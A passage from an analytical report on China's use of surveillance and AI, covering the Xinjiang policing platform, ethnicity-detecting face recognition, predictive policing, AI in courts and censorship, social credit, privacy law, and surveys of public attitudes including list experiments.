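The app also lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. Unauthorised preaching and donations to mosques also count as warning signs. Officials can explain a missing ID card by selecting that the holder is undergoing "political education", which supports the evidence that the camps existed.

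Petrol stations in Xinjiang have recorded number plates and drivers' ID cards since 2016. If a man buys petrol for his sister's car, the platform can detect the mismatch and send a task to a local official, who questions him, chooses an explanation from a menu and decides whether the police should investigate further. The process can be faster at checkpoints, where the platform can send officers instructions to collect more information, hold someone for questioning or arrest them immediately.

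Former residents described how this affected them. One man set off an alarm when he entered a shopping centre a week after leaving a police detention centre. The police told him that the list changed every day and agreed that he should stay at home. In another family, the authorities detained a mother and son because the mother had called her daughter using a SIM card registered to the son.

According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019, the platform identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training" and placed 706 in criminal detention.

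Little of this required advanced AI. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to follow simple rules that called for an investigation whenever a specified event occurred. The platform's reach depended on the amount of data and on a large workforce, including 200,000 officials the authorities had sent to visit people's homes since 2014. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to take even trivial alerts seriously.

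The platform could treat Uyghurs unfairly even though it collected data on everyone in Xinjiang and most of its triggers did not mention ethnicity or religion. Uyghurs were more likely than their Han Chinese neighbours to have relatives in Turkey or Kazakhstan or to donate to a mosque, so apparently neutral rules could affect them much more. European law would treat this as possible indirect discrimination. A sample alert in the app's code mentioned religion directly, describing a suspect as showing strong religiousness.

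The method has limits because the researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers. They could see the app's questions but not how often officials asked them. They examined only one version, from November 2017, and the central system remains largely unknown. Code can also mislead, as with the app's software from the facial recognition company Face++, which did not work. The company said it had no connection with the platform.

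### The UN assessment and later evidence

OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, examined a wider range of evidence. It interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detainees or staff in Xinjiang facilities, and studied Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images and leaked files. The office considered several of the leaked files very likely to be authentic but did not use any of them as the only basis for a finding.

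The assessment describes a consistent pattern of electronic surveillance directed at Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. Downloading religious material or contacting people abroad could lead to a police visit and possibly detention. Interviewees also described checkpoints that lengthened a two-and-a-half-hour journey to nine hours. According to other reports OHCHR cites, guards checked minorities systematically while other travellers used "green channels". OHCHR judged the focus on these groups likely to be discriminatory in intent, effect or both.

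The UN office concluded that China's detentions and other abuses might amount to crimes against humanity. Amnesty International had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, according to its *China* (2025). But the two findings on surveillance are not fully independent, because the UN office cites both the app study and Amnesty's earlier work. The office's own interviews are the more valuable addition.

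| Claim about Xinjiang | Main evidence | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The state detained very large numbers of people in camps | Leaked files, official documents, satellite images, former detainees | Vocational training for people who had committed minor offences |
| The platform flagged lawful behaviour | App code, leaked bulletins, former residents | Prevention of terrorism |
| Authorities removed many mosques and shrines | Satellite images, visits by reporters | Rebuilding of unsafe sites |
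| A school in Yanqi tracks its students | One contract and its specifications | Dormitory management |

Satellite images are good evidence that a building is gone, but not of who ordered the demolition or why. For example, they show that the buildings of the Imam Asim Shrine, a pilgrimage site in southern Xinjiang, were gone by December 2017. Without proper access to the region, OHCHR could not say with confidence how many religious sites the authorities had destroyed.

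Later evidence suggests that the system has changed form. Some camps appear to have closed, but hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison, according to Human Rights Watch's *China decade of impunity for crimes against Uyghurs* (2026), which bases this on official figures. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *China's Repression of the Uyghurs Remains Dire* (2025) found that all the policies behind the accusations of mass atrocities were continuing and some were expanding.

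Outside pressure may have helped to close camps. ICIJ (2026) reports academic research that credits journalists, campaigners and scholars with pushing the authorities to dismantle parts of the system. ICIJ has an obvious interest in this conclusion because its own investigation is among those credited. In *Hardwired Repression*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) instead describes the closures as a tactical change from conspicuous camps to less visible forced labour. Both explanations could be true, since a government under scrutiny has reason to choose methods that are harder to detect.

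Kondi searched about 420,000 approved projects in Xinjiang for references to data centres. One result was an October 2024 contract, worth 796,900 yuan, for a vocational school in Yanqi. It specified 15 facial recognition devices to control the canteen and buildings, and automatic alerts with photographs when students broke a curfew. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state paramilitary organisation under Western sanctions. The contract is good evidence of what the school ordered, but it does not show how staff used the equipment, and Kondi warns against generalising from it.

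### The government's defence

China presents its policies in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. Attacks in Xinjiang and other parts of China killed scores of people, and some Uyghurs fought with armed groups in Afghanistan and Syria. In a 2019 policy paper, the government said that since 2014 it had broken up 1,588 violent gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. The government also says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2016 and that its policies have reduced poverty.

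The Chinese government rejected the UN assessment as disinformation from anti-China forces and wrote a long reply, which the UN office published with the assessment. The government had tried to prevent publication, according to a leaked letter described in Amnesty International's *Long delayed UN report must spur accountability for crimes against humanity* (2022). In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the assessment. The vote shows that China had diplomatic support, but the council did not examine the evidence.

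Terrorism can explain why surveillance increased after 2014, but not why it took this form. The app checked for violent videos and relatives of suicide bombers, but most of its other triggers had no clear connection with violence. Terrorism also does not easily explain the scale of detention. Estimates of the camp population reach one million, about 77 times the number of terrorists the government said it had arrested.

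The absence of attacks is also hard to interpret. The authorities control information about violence in Xinjiang, and they introduced so many measures at once that nobody can separate the effect of the platform from that of armed checkpoints or mass detention. Even if the platform did prevent attacks, this would not justify detaining people for using WhatsApp.

### Software that recognises ethnicity

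Some police systems have sorted people by ethnicity directly. In April 2019 Paul Mozur reported in the *New York Times* that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had run 500,000 checks in one month on whether people were Uyghur. Nearly two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018. The company CloudWalk advertised a system that could alert the police if the number of Uyghurs in a neighbourhood rose from one to six within 20 days.

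In December 2020 the *Washington Post* and IPVM, a company that researches video surveillance, published a Huawei test report from 2018. Huawei had tested software from Megvii, the developer of Face++, and recorded that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed. Both companies confirmed that the document was real. Huawei said that nobody had used the function outside the test, and Megvii said that its products did not target ethnic groups.

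A police tender is evidence of demand, and an advertisement or test report is evidence that a company offered the function or tried to build it. Only the Sanmenxia records show police using it on a large scale, and they come from one newspaper's investigation. The evidence that several forces wanted such software is much stronger than the evidence of how many still use it. Kondi lists looking Uyghur among the triggers in Xinjiang, but this comes from a summary of earlier research and is not new confirmation.

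None of these documents gives a reliable error rate. In a hypothetical example, police scan 500,000 faces, 500 of which belong to Uyghurs. The software recognises 90% of the Uyghurs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. This produces 450 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so about 92% of the people flagged are not Uyghur. Better software would reduce these mistakes but make the discrimination more effective. Accuracy testing is useful for medical scans, but it cannot make this use fair.

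### Predictive policing

Police outside Xinjiang also try to identify troublemakers in advance. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that tens of thousands of people could not leave their province, or in some cases their home, because the authorities had labelled them a risk. The reporters used classified papers from a Chinese military contractor and more than 20,000 leaked emails, according to the Associated Press's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*. The documents also showed that American companies, especially IBM, helped design police systems. IBM and other companies that replied said they had complied with all laws and export controls.

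Chinese police have long had more data than they could process, the pseudonymous security researcher NetAskari explains in *Smart policing with Chinese characters*. Language models could ease this problem. In February 2025 Hangzhou said it had added DeepSeek's R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu, said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Ryan and colleagues collected many such announcements for ASPI but judged that the use of generative AI in city surveillance was at an early stage. Officials had reason to publicise DeepSeek that spring, when it was a national success story, and their announcements do not show how well the systems work.

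The same platform can provide ordinary services and political control, and residents who welcome the services might never learn of the control. A procurement document for Zhangjiang, the technology district in Shanghai, included requests for software to detect illegally parked cars and street vendors, and for an alarm when crowds gathered, without specifying which crowds.

Newer evidence comes from leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a company that sells internet censorship systems. They describe tools in development that would use people's location and internet records to estimate their political risk. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) discusses the leaks. HRIC also covered the tools, as did the *New York Times*, according to OODA Loop's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show*. These accounts all rely on Vanderbilt University's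 research on the documents, so they count as one source. The plans also do not prove that the tools work or that police have bought them.

A leak about the tracking of foreigners is better corroborated. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) reports that NetAskari found an unsecured website built for police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, which held real people's records rather than the invented test data NetAskari had expected. HRIC reports that Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for the *Telegraph*, found her passport number there, along with 78 sightings of her at one intersection. Her account confirms that the data were real, but the site appears to have been a demonstration version, so it is unclear whether police used it in daily work.

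### AI in courts and prisons

Shanghai has used software in criminal cases since 2019. The "206 System", built by the voice recognition company iFlyTek, checks evidence and advises on whether to arrest a suspect or suspend a sentence. Two academics with access to it found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. An unemployed migrant could therefore look riskier than a local homeowner accused of the same offence. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, model or accuracy.

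Chinese courts have good reasons to use such software, since they have large backlogs and their sentences for similar crimes have varied widely. The Supreme People's Court insists that AI may only assist judges. But Ryan and colleagues point out that the Party controls the police, prosecutors and courts, which leaves defence lawyers little chance to challenge a bad recommendation. In 2024 only 418 defendants nationwide won an acquittal.

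Prisons are trying language models as well. Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments, and to predict their behavior. The state also funds models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which commercial models handle poorly because the market is small. It does so partly to monitor what people say in those languages, so the models can expose minority-language speakers to more surveillance even as they widen access.

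### How censors use language models

A language model can help a censor find criticism that contains no banned word. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a model that flags sensitive content. The examples include complaints about rural poverty and police who extort money from business owners. One uses the old saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", about followers who desert a leader who loses power, and a keyword filter would probably not detect its political meaning.

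The dataset's most recent entries date from December 2024. Nobody has established who built it or whether a censor used the finished model. The anonymous researcher NetAskari found this leak too, on an unsecured server, so two of the most striking recent discoveries depend on the same person. Other evidence supports the broader claim that companies automate censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance openly sell moderation software to smaller companies, which need it to meet China's content rules. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still needed people for cultural and political judgments.

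### The social credit system

Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who runs the website China Law Translate, argued in *China through a glass, darkly* (2017) that foreign reports on social credit had combined several separate things: court blacklists, regulators' files on companies, local experiments and Sesame Credit, a private score from the payment company Ant. He rejected the description, often found in these reports, of social credit as an AI system that watches every citizen and turns their behaviour into one score. The government's 2014 plan for the system did not propose a score for every citizen.

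The blacklist that affects individuals most seriously covers people who are able to obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, but fail to do so. They cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. The list held about 8.5 million people in late 2023, less than 1% of Chinese adults. People are added to it by a court decision, not by an algorithm that evaluates their friends or shopping.

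Blacklists can still be unjust. The journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case, published an apology that the court did not accept, and found in 2017 that he could no longer buy a plane ticket. Publishing debtors' names can also humiliate them, and a travel ban can make it harder to earn the money they owe. Daum did not deny such problems. Addressing them requires better notice, appeals and limits on punishment, and debating an imaginary score does little to bring about those reforms.

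Most of the social credit system concerns companies. Every business has an 18-digit "unified social credit code", which is an identification number, not a rating. Regulators attach licences, penalties and inspection results to it, and some also grade companies on particular subjects, such as tax compliance. For example, a food company with repeated safety violations may face more inspections and lose public contracts. Many other countries keep similar records, but Chinese agencies share them more widely with each other, so one violation can have consequences in several areas.

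Local pilots came closest to the popular image of China's social credit system. In Rongcheng, Shandong, residents started with 1,000 points, lost some for offences such as traffic violations and gained some for volunteering. High scorers got benefits such as cheaper heating. An earlier scheme in Suining County, Jiangsu, deducted points for some forms of petitioning, and even state media criticised it. In 2019 a senior planning official said that local scores could be used to reward people but not to punish them. The State Council told agencies in December 2020 that penalties needed a legal basis, and Rongcheng later made its scheme voluntary.

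The rest of the surveillance evidence is just as serious once the myth is corrected. The Xinjiang platform came much closer to the feared system, although it sent officials lists of suspects rather than scoring the public. It worked in secret, whereas debtors can look up the court blacklist and know which judgment put them there.

### Privacy rules for companies and the state

Critics say that China's data rules restrict companies far more than the state. The Personal Information Protection Law covers both, but most companies rely mainly on consent as their legal ground for using personal data, while government bodies can usually rely on their official duties. Government bodies can also sometimes use people's data without telling them. For cameras in public places, the law requires a sign and a public security purpose. A shop that wanted to study its customers would struggle to show such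 a purpose, whereas police ordinarily use cameras for public security.

In July 2022, the CAC imposed a multibillion-yuan fine on Didi. The same month, an anonymous hacker offered to sell what seemed to be a Shanghai police database with records on up to a billion people. Reporters called some of the people listed in a sample of the records, and they confirmed details about themselves. In that case, the authorities never announced a penalty or even publicly acknowledged the leak.

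Individuals have had some success in suing companies. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, bought an annual pass to a wildlife park in Hangzhou in 2019 and agreed to give a fingerprint. When the park switched to facial recognition, Guo sued. In November 2020 a court awarded him 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data, and in 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprints too. The case encouraged public debate but set a narrow precedent. Guo won mainly because the park had changed the terms of their contract, and people filmed by police cameras have no contract with the police.

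The facial recognition measures that took effect on 1 June 2025 would help someone in Guo's position. A business may not make face scans the only way to prove identity if another method serves the same purpose. It must also assess the risks beforehand and register with the CAC's provincial office once it holds the facial data of 100,000 people. The measures ban facial recognition devices in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets.

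The measures do much less to limit the police. The Ministry of Public Security issued them jointly with the CAC, and they allow facial recognition in public places if it is necessary for public security. They also exempt research and algorithm training. A 2023 draft would have banned using facial recognition to analyse people's ethnicity, race or religion without their consent, except for national and public security, but the final version has no such clause. The draft would probably still have allowed a police "Uyghur alarm", but it would have restricted private companies more clearly.

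The state sometimes limits its own surveillance. A State Council regulation on public video systems, in force since April 2025, also covers cameras that government bodies install and requires officials to follow approval procedures when they view or copy recordings. In April 2024, police in Shanghai told hotels to stop forcing guests with valid ID to scan their faces. These measures improve daily privacy, but the police still supervise much of their own surveillance, and no independent body can inspect a system such as the Xinjiang platform.

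### The national online identity

A newer scheme also protects people from companies while giving the state a larger role. Since 15 July 2025, people in China have been able to apply to a government service for an online identity number and certificate. They prove who they are with an official document and a face scan. When they register with a shopping app, for example, the service confirms their identity to the app, which normally does not receive their name or ID number.

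Chinese law already requires many online services to verify users' real identities, so hundreds of companies may hold copies of the same person's details, and any copy could leak. A certificate from one service would reduce the number of copies. Officials stress that the scheme is voluntary.

Chinese legal scholars criticised the proposed national online identity service soon after the government published a draft in July 2024. Lao Dongyan of Tsinghua University compared it to installing a monitor on each person's online activity. Police can already ask platforms who is behind an account, but they must approach each one separately. A central service could record which platforms a person uses, and losing its approval could shut someone out of many of them at once. Shen Kui of Peking University warned that people might become afraid to speak or search freely online. Lao's post soon disappeared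 from the social media site Weibo, which also suspended her account.

The final rules kept the scheme voluntary and required platforms to treat people who verify their identity in other ways equally. About 6 million of China's 1.1 billion internet users had activated an online identity by May 2025. However, the facial recognition measures encourage companies to verify identities through the service. If the largest apps make it the easiest way to register, most people may eventually join without any law requiring them to.

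## Surveys of Chinese citizens

Large majorities of Chinese people tell pollsters that they trust AI and accept facial recognition and social credit. Trust in AI and acceptance of facial recognition are much higher in China than in Germany, Britain or the United States. But some people hide criticism from pollsters, and many know little about how the state uses these systems. When researchers give people more anonymity, fewer say they support the government, though usually at least half still do.

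### Approval of social credit

Genia Kostka of the Free University of Berlin ran the best-known survey on social credit. Between February and April 2018, 2,209 people aged 14 to 65 answered it online. The sample matched China's internet users by age, sex and region. Kostka's own summary, *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, published by MERICS, reports that 80% approved of social credit systems somewhat or strongly, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Half of the respondents approved strongly.

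Most respondents who approved of social credit probably had a private score in mind. More than 80% of respondents used a commercial scheme, usually Sesame Credit, which offered people with high scores benefits such as rentals without a deposit. Although 43% lived in a place with a government pilot, only 11% of those residents knew they were part of one. The 80% approval rate is therefore weak evidence of support for court blacklists or for local schemes that punish people.

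Approval was highest among older, wealthier, better-educated and urban people. Kostka suggests that well-off city residents approve because they can use more of the benefits. *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises a 2020 online survey of 1,173 urban adults that found a similar pattern. However, Communist Party members in that survey were less supportive than other respondents. If respondents had simply been repeating the official line, Party members should have been among the most supportive.

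Three-quarters of Kostka's respondents also thought that Chinese society had a trust problem and that social credit would be a good way to tackle it, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*. They worried little about the government misusing their data, but mainly because most assumed that the intelligence services could already get it, which is closer to resignation than to consent.

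### Facial recognition in four countries

In *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) compared attitudes to facial recognition in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. In August and September 2019 they recruited 6,633 people through more than 100 apps and mobile websites, which offered small rewards such as vouchers. They set quotas for age and sex, and in China also for region. After excluding the 8% who had never heard of the technology, they had 1,628 respondents in China and between 1,409 and 1,538 in each of the other countries.

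| Attitude to facial recognition | China | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
| Neutral | 25% | 31% | 28% | 28% |
| Oppose it | 9% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Accept it if the central government manages it | 60% | 37% | 47% | 35% |
| Accept it if a private company manages it | 17% | 15% | 20% | 30% |

Chinese respondents were no more willing than Germans or Britons to trust a private company with the technology, but they stood out for their trust in the central government. This fits China's privacy rules, which restrict companies much more than the police. The rules may reflect public opinion, or years of official warnings about companies may have shaped that opinion.

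The answers also depended on the wording. When Kostka and colleagues asked about government use of facial recognition without naming a level of government, acceptance in China was 51%, compared with 71% for private use.

### Trust in AI

The public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. According to Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. The Chinese figure had risen by 9 points in two years. A smaller share of Chinese respondents, 54%, embraced the growing use of AI, and 10% rejected it.

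Other polls found similar results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, as cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45% of Americans. Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at China's two leading universities for *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) and found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm.

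Chinese respondents express trust in most institutions, so part of the gap between China and the United States in trust in AI may have little to do with AI. In Edelman (2026), average trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations was 80% in China, the joint highest of 28 countries, and 47% in the United States. That gap is 33 points, compared with 55 for trust in AI. The two polls are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a general readiness to express trust explains much of the AI gap and leaves a good deal unexplained.

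Edelman also left some political questions out of its survey in China, including whether respondents trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI. In the other four countries, only 24% to 38% of respondents did. Edelman's figures therefore cannot show how far Chinese respondents' trust in the technology extends to the officials who govern it.

People in other countries have much less confidence in China's rules. Across 25 countries, a median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the EU, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025).

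### The harms people name

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of 10,294 Chinese adults. It introduces the term "vigilant trust" to describe people who trust AI but remain aware of its risks.

Privacy is the concern that surveys document best. In 2018, CCTV and Tencent's research arm surveyed 8,000 people, and 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy (Soo, 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). Kostka and colleagues cite another survey, of 6,100 people, in which 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% would have preferred to prove their identity in a traditional way rather than by face scan. Many people who accept facial recognition would therefore like an alternative, which the 2025 measures now require businesses to offer.

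Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2023) later studied government facial recognition in the same four countries, adding interviews to an online survey. Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance* reports that privacy was the common factor behind approval or rejection in every country, and that the researchers were surprised by how much Chinese respondents emphasized it.

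Edelman asked people to choose between pairs of predictions about generative AI. In China, 39% thought business leaders would not be fully honest with employees about job cuts, compared with 70% in the United States. Edelman also asked whether "people like me" would be left behind or gain real advantages.

| Expect to be left behind | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-income quarter | 36% | 71% | 65% |
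| Middle half | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| Highest-income quarter | 21% | 38% | 47% |

Chinese respondents were more optimistic than Americans at every income level, but the gap between rich and poor was nearly as large in China (15 points) as in the United States (18 points). More than a third of the poorest Chinese respondents did not expect to share in the benefits the government promises to everyone.

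**Unequal treatment.** The 2019 Beijing survey showed that price discrimination worries many consumers, but respondents seldom mention discrimination against social groups. When Kostka and colleagues asked what facial recognition would lead to, Chinese respondents chose discrimination least often and British respondents most often. The researchers suggest that the British media may have covered the subject more. Chinese respondents who did expect discrimination were less likely to accept the technology, so the number may be low more because people rarely hear about the problem than because they are indifferent to it.

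Kostka's interviews on social credit dealt more directly with equal treatment. Some interviewees feared that the same standards might not apply to "people in powerful positions". Another described how hard it would be to repair a low score after a long illness or money problems.

### How a list experiment works

People who fear punishment may give the answer they think the government wants. A list experiment lets them express a sensitive opinion without revealing it to anyone.

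Suppose researchers divide 2,000 people at random into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", "I consider myself a sports fan" and "I enjoy getting up early". The second group sees the same three and a fourth, "I support the police using facial recognition in my street". Each person reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

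| Group | Statements on the list | Average number agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 harmless | 1.6 |
| Second | 3 harmless and 1 sensitive | 2.2 |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the extra 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, which means about 60% of people support the police cameras. If 85% had said they supported them when asked directly, about 25% of the population would have been hiding their real view.

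The method protects people only if their answers are ambiguous. Someone in the second group who answers "none" reveals that they oppose the cameras. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements so that nearly everyone will agree with some but not all of them. The method is also less precise than a direct question. With two groups of 1,000, the estimate of 60% could easily be wrong by 8 points in either direction, while a direct question to all 2,000 people would have a margin of less than 2 points.

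### Hidden disapproval

*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) used an online survey of 1,602 people, conducted in spring 2018, just after China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick) used two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, conducted in June and November 2020.

| Opinion | Study | Asked directly | Estimated from lists |
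|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | Nicholson and Huang | 90% | 77% |
| Trusts the local government | Nicholson and Huang | 72% | 67% |
| Supports abolishing the term limit | Nicholson and Huang | 60% | 37% |
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | Carter and colleagues | about 95% | 65–70% |
| Thinks the government works for the people | Carter and colleagues | 90–94% | about 65% |
| Thinks China's system of government is the best | Carter and colleagues | 85–89% | just over 50% |

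Both teams found that people exaggerate their support, but they disagree about how much and what it means. Carter and colleagues put the average exaggeration at 28.5 points, twice the average that an earlier review found for authoritarian regimes. They think even their list estimates are too high, because people may still fear online surveillance. As evidence, they note that support was higher for Xi than for the political system. A simpler explanation is that some people like the leader more than the system.

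The results of earlier list experiments also differ. A face-to-face survey in 2012 and 2013 found an exaggeration of only 4 points, while two online studies found 25 and 28 points. Carter and colleagues point out that interviewers have seen people count statements on their fingers, which would defeat the list's purpose of concealing individual answers.

Through the list, about 40% of respondents agreed that they would not protest because they were afraid of the consequences. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, only 8% of those unwilling to protest gave that reason. The comparison is not quite fair, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for government policy, while the lists let them agree with both. Even so, this difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

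Neutral answers can hide opposition too. Nicholson and Huang found that most people who said they neither supported nor opposed abolishing the term limit did not support it in the list experiment. Some of the 19% who were neutral about social credit may also have been hiding opposition.

Direct survey questions can make the less supportive group appear more supportive. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese to say they supported Xi. In the list experiment, however, support was about 20 points higher among Han Chinese than among minorities. The most likely explanation is that minorities conceal their views more because they face more repression.

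This undermines the facial recognition survey's finding that belonging to an ethnic minority made no clear difference to acceptance. Kostka and colleagues asked directly, so fear could have hidden a real difference. Also, only 341 respondents came from western China, too few to reveal anything reliable about Uyghurs or Tibetans. Acceptance was a little lower in the west (63%) than in the richer east (70%).

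Wealth may distort answers in a similar way. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes exaggerated their trust in government, whereas those with low incomes did not. Wealthy people could also be exaggerating some of their extra support for social credit because they have more to lose.

Neither team asked about AI. If people exaggerated their acceptance of facial recognition as much as their support for the central government or its leaders (roughly 14 to 28 points), true acceptance in China would be between 39% and 53%, about the same as in Germany, Britain and the United States. That correction is probably too large, since criticising facial recognition is less dangerous than criticising Xi. Still, hidden opinions could account for much of the difference between countries.

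### What happens when people learn more

Survey respondents can answer honestly about a system while knowing only the official account of it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested this with 750 students at three Chinese universities in 2019. One group received no extra information. A second read about the use of social credit to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. A third read about its use for repression, for example against someone who had criticised the government. A fourth read about both uses.

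Students' average support for the social credit system was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about its repressive use lowered support by 12%, or about 0.9 points, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. The effect was larger among students who relied entirely on state media. Learning about the system's role in public order did not raise support, probably because students had heard that argument many times. Xu and colleagues also examined 646 state media reports on social credit. Only 2.8% were negative, and a single sentence in one report mentioned political repression.

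In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, support was higher among those who had learned about social credit from state media. This correlation alone is weak evidence, since people who already trust the government may prefer its news. The experiment is more convincing because students were randomly assigned texts to read. However, elite students are not typical citizens, and one short text may have only a brief effect. Support also remained at about 6.6 out of 10, so most of it did not depend on ignorance of this one fact.

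Two other experiments suggest that opinions on state control can change quickly:

- *Knowing Is Disturbing* combines a survey experiment in China with 50 interviews. Information about digital surveillance and censorship made people only slightly more negative in their emotions, but it greatly reduced their positive ones.
- Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people short videos about a proposed public security law. Without a video, about 11% were willing to send the government an objection. The share fell to about 7% after nationalist videos and rose to 18% after critical ones.

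Censorship matters a great deal if a few short videos can have this effect, because the authorities can decide which kind of video people see every day.

### Who is missing

Most of these surveys took place online. In 2018, the year of Kostka's social credit survey, most rural people were still offline. Poorer, less educated and rural people were the most likely to be missing, and they approved of social credit less, so the 80% approval figure probably overstates support in the whole population. The facial recognition survey excluded anyone over 65 and recruited app users who were willing to answer questions for a reward. They may have been more comfortable with technology than others their age.

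Better internet access has reduced this problem, but surveys still miss people who are in detention or too frightened to take part. The political climate also affects which surveys are possible. Researchers have studied political attitudes in China continuously since the 1980s, but conditions have become more restrictive under Xi, according to China Leadership Monitor.

### Legitimacy or fear?

Some writers treat high approval as evidence that the Chinese model is legitimate. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, points out that several independent surveys found high approval, including one from Harvard in which 93% were satisfied with the national government. Hickel also argues that a majority still supports the government after list experiments correct for respondents' fear of criticizing it. Nicholson and Huang add that their respondents trusted the central government more than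 local officials and were much less keen on abolishing the term limit. These differences suggest that respondents were expressing real opinions.

Carter and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and advise scholars to stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China. Their advice is sound for questions about the Party and its leaders, where nearly a third of the apparent support may be false. It is less persuasive for questions about chatbots or facial-recognition payments, which people use every day and can judge for themselves.

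Each reading explains part of the evidence. Chinese enthusiasm for AI as a consumer technology is probably genuine, given how quickly people have adopted it. Approval of state surveillance is a much less reliable sign of support, because it combines real concern about crime and fraud with fear, resignation and a lack of information. People who have heard only about the punishment of drunk drivers and dishonest shops have not agreed to the punishment of critics.

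Even sincere majority support would not settle the question of fairness. The harms of the Xinjiang platform fall on a small minority, whose members are hard to survey and have the strongest reasons to lie. A Shanghai shopper's honest approval of police cameras, for example, is not evidence that the police treat Uyghurs fairly.
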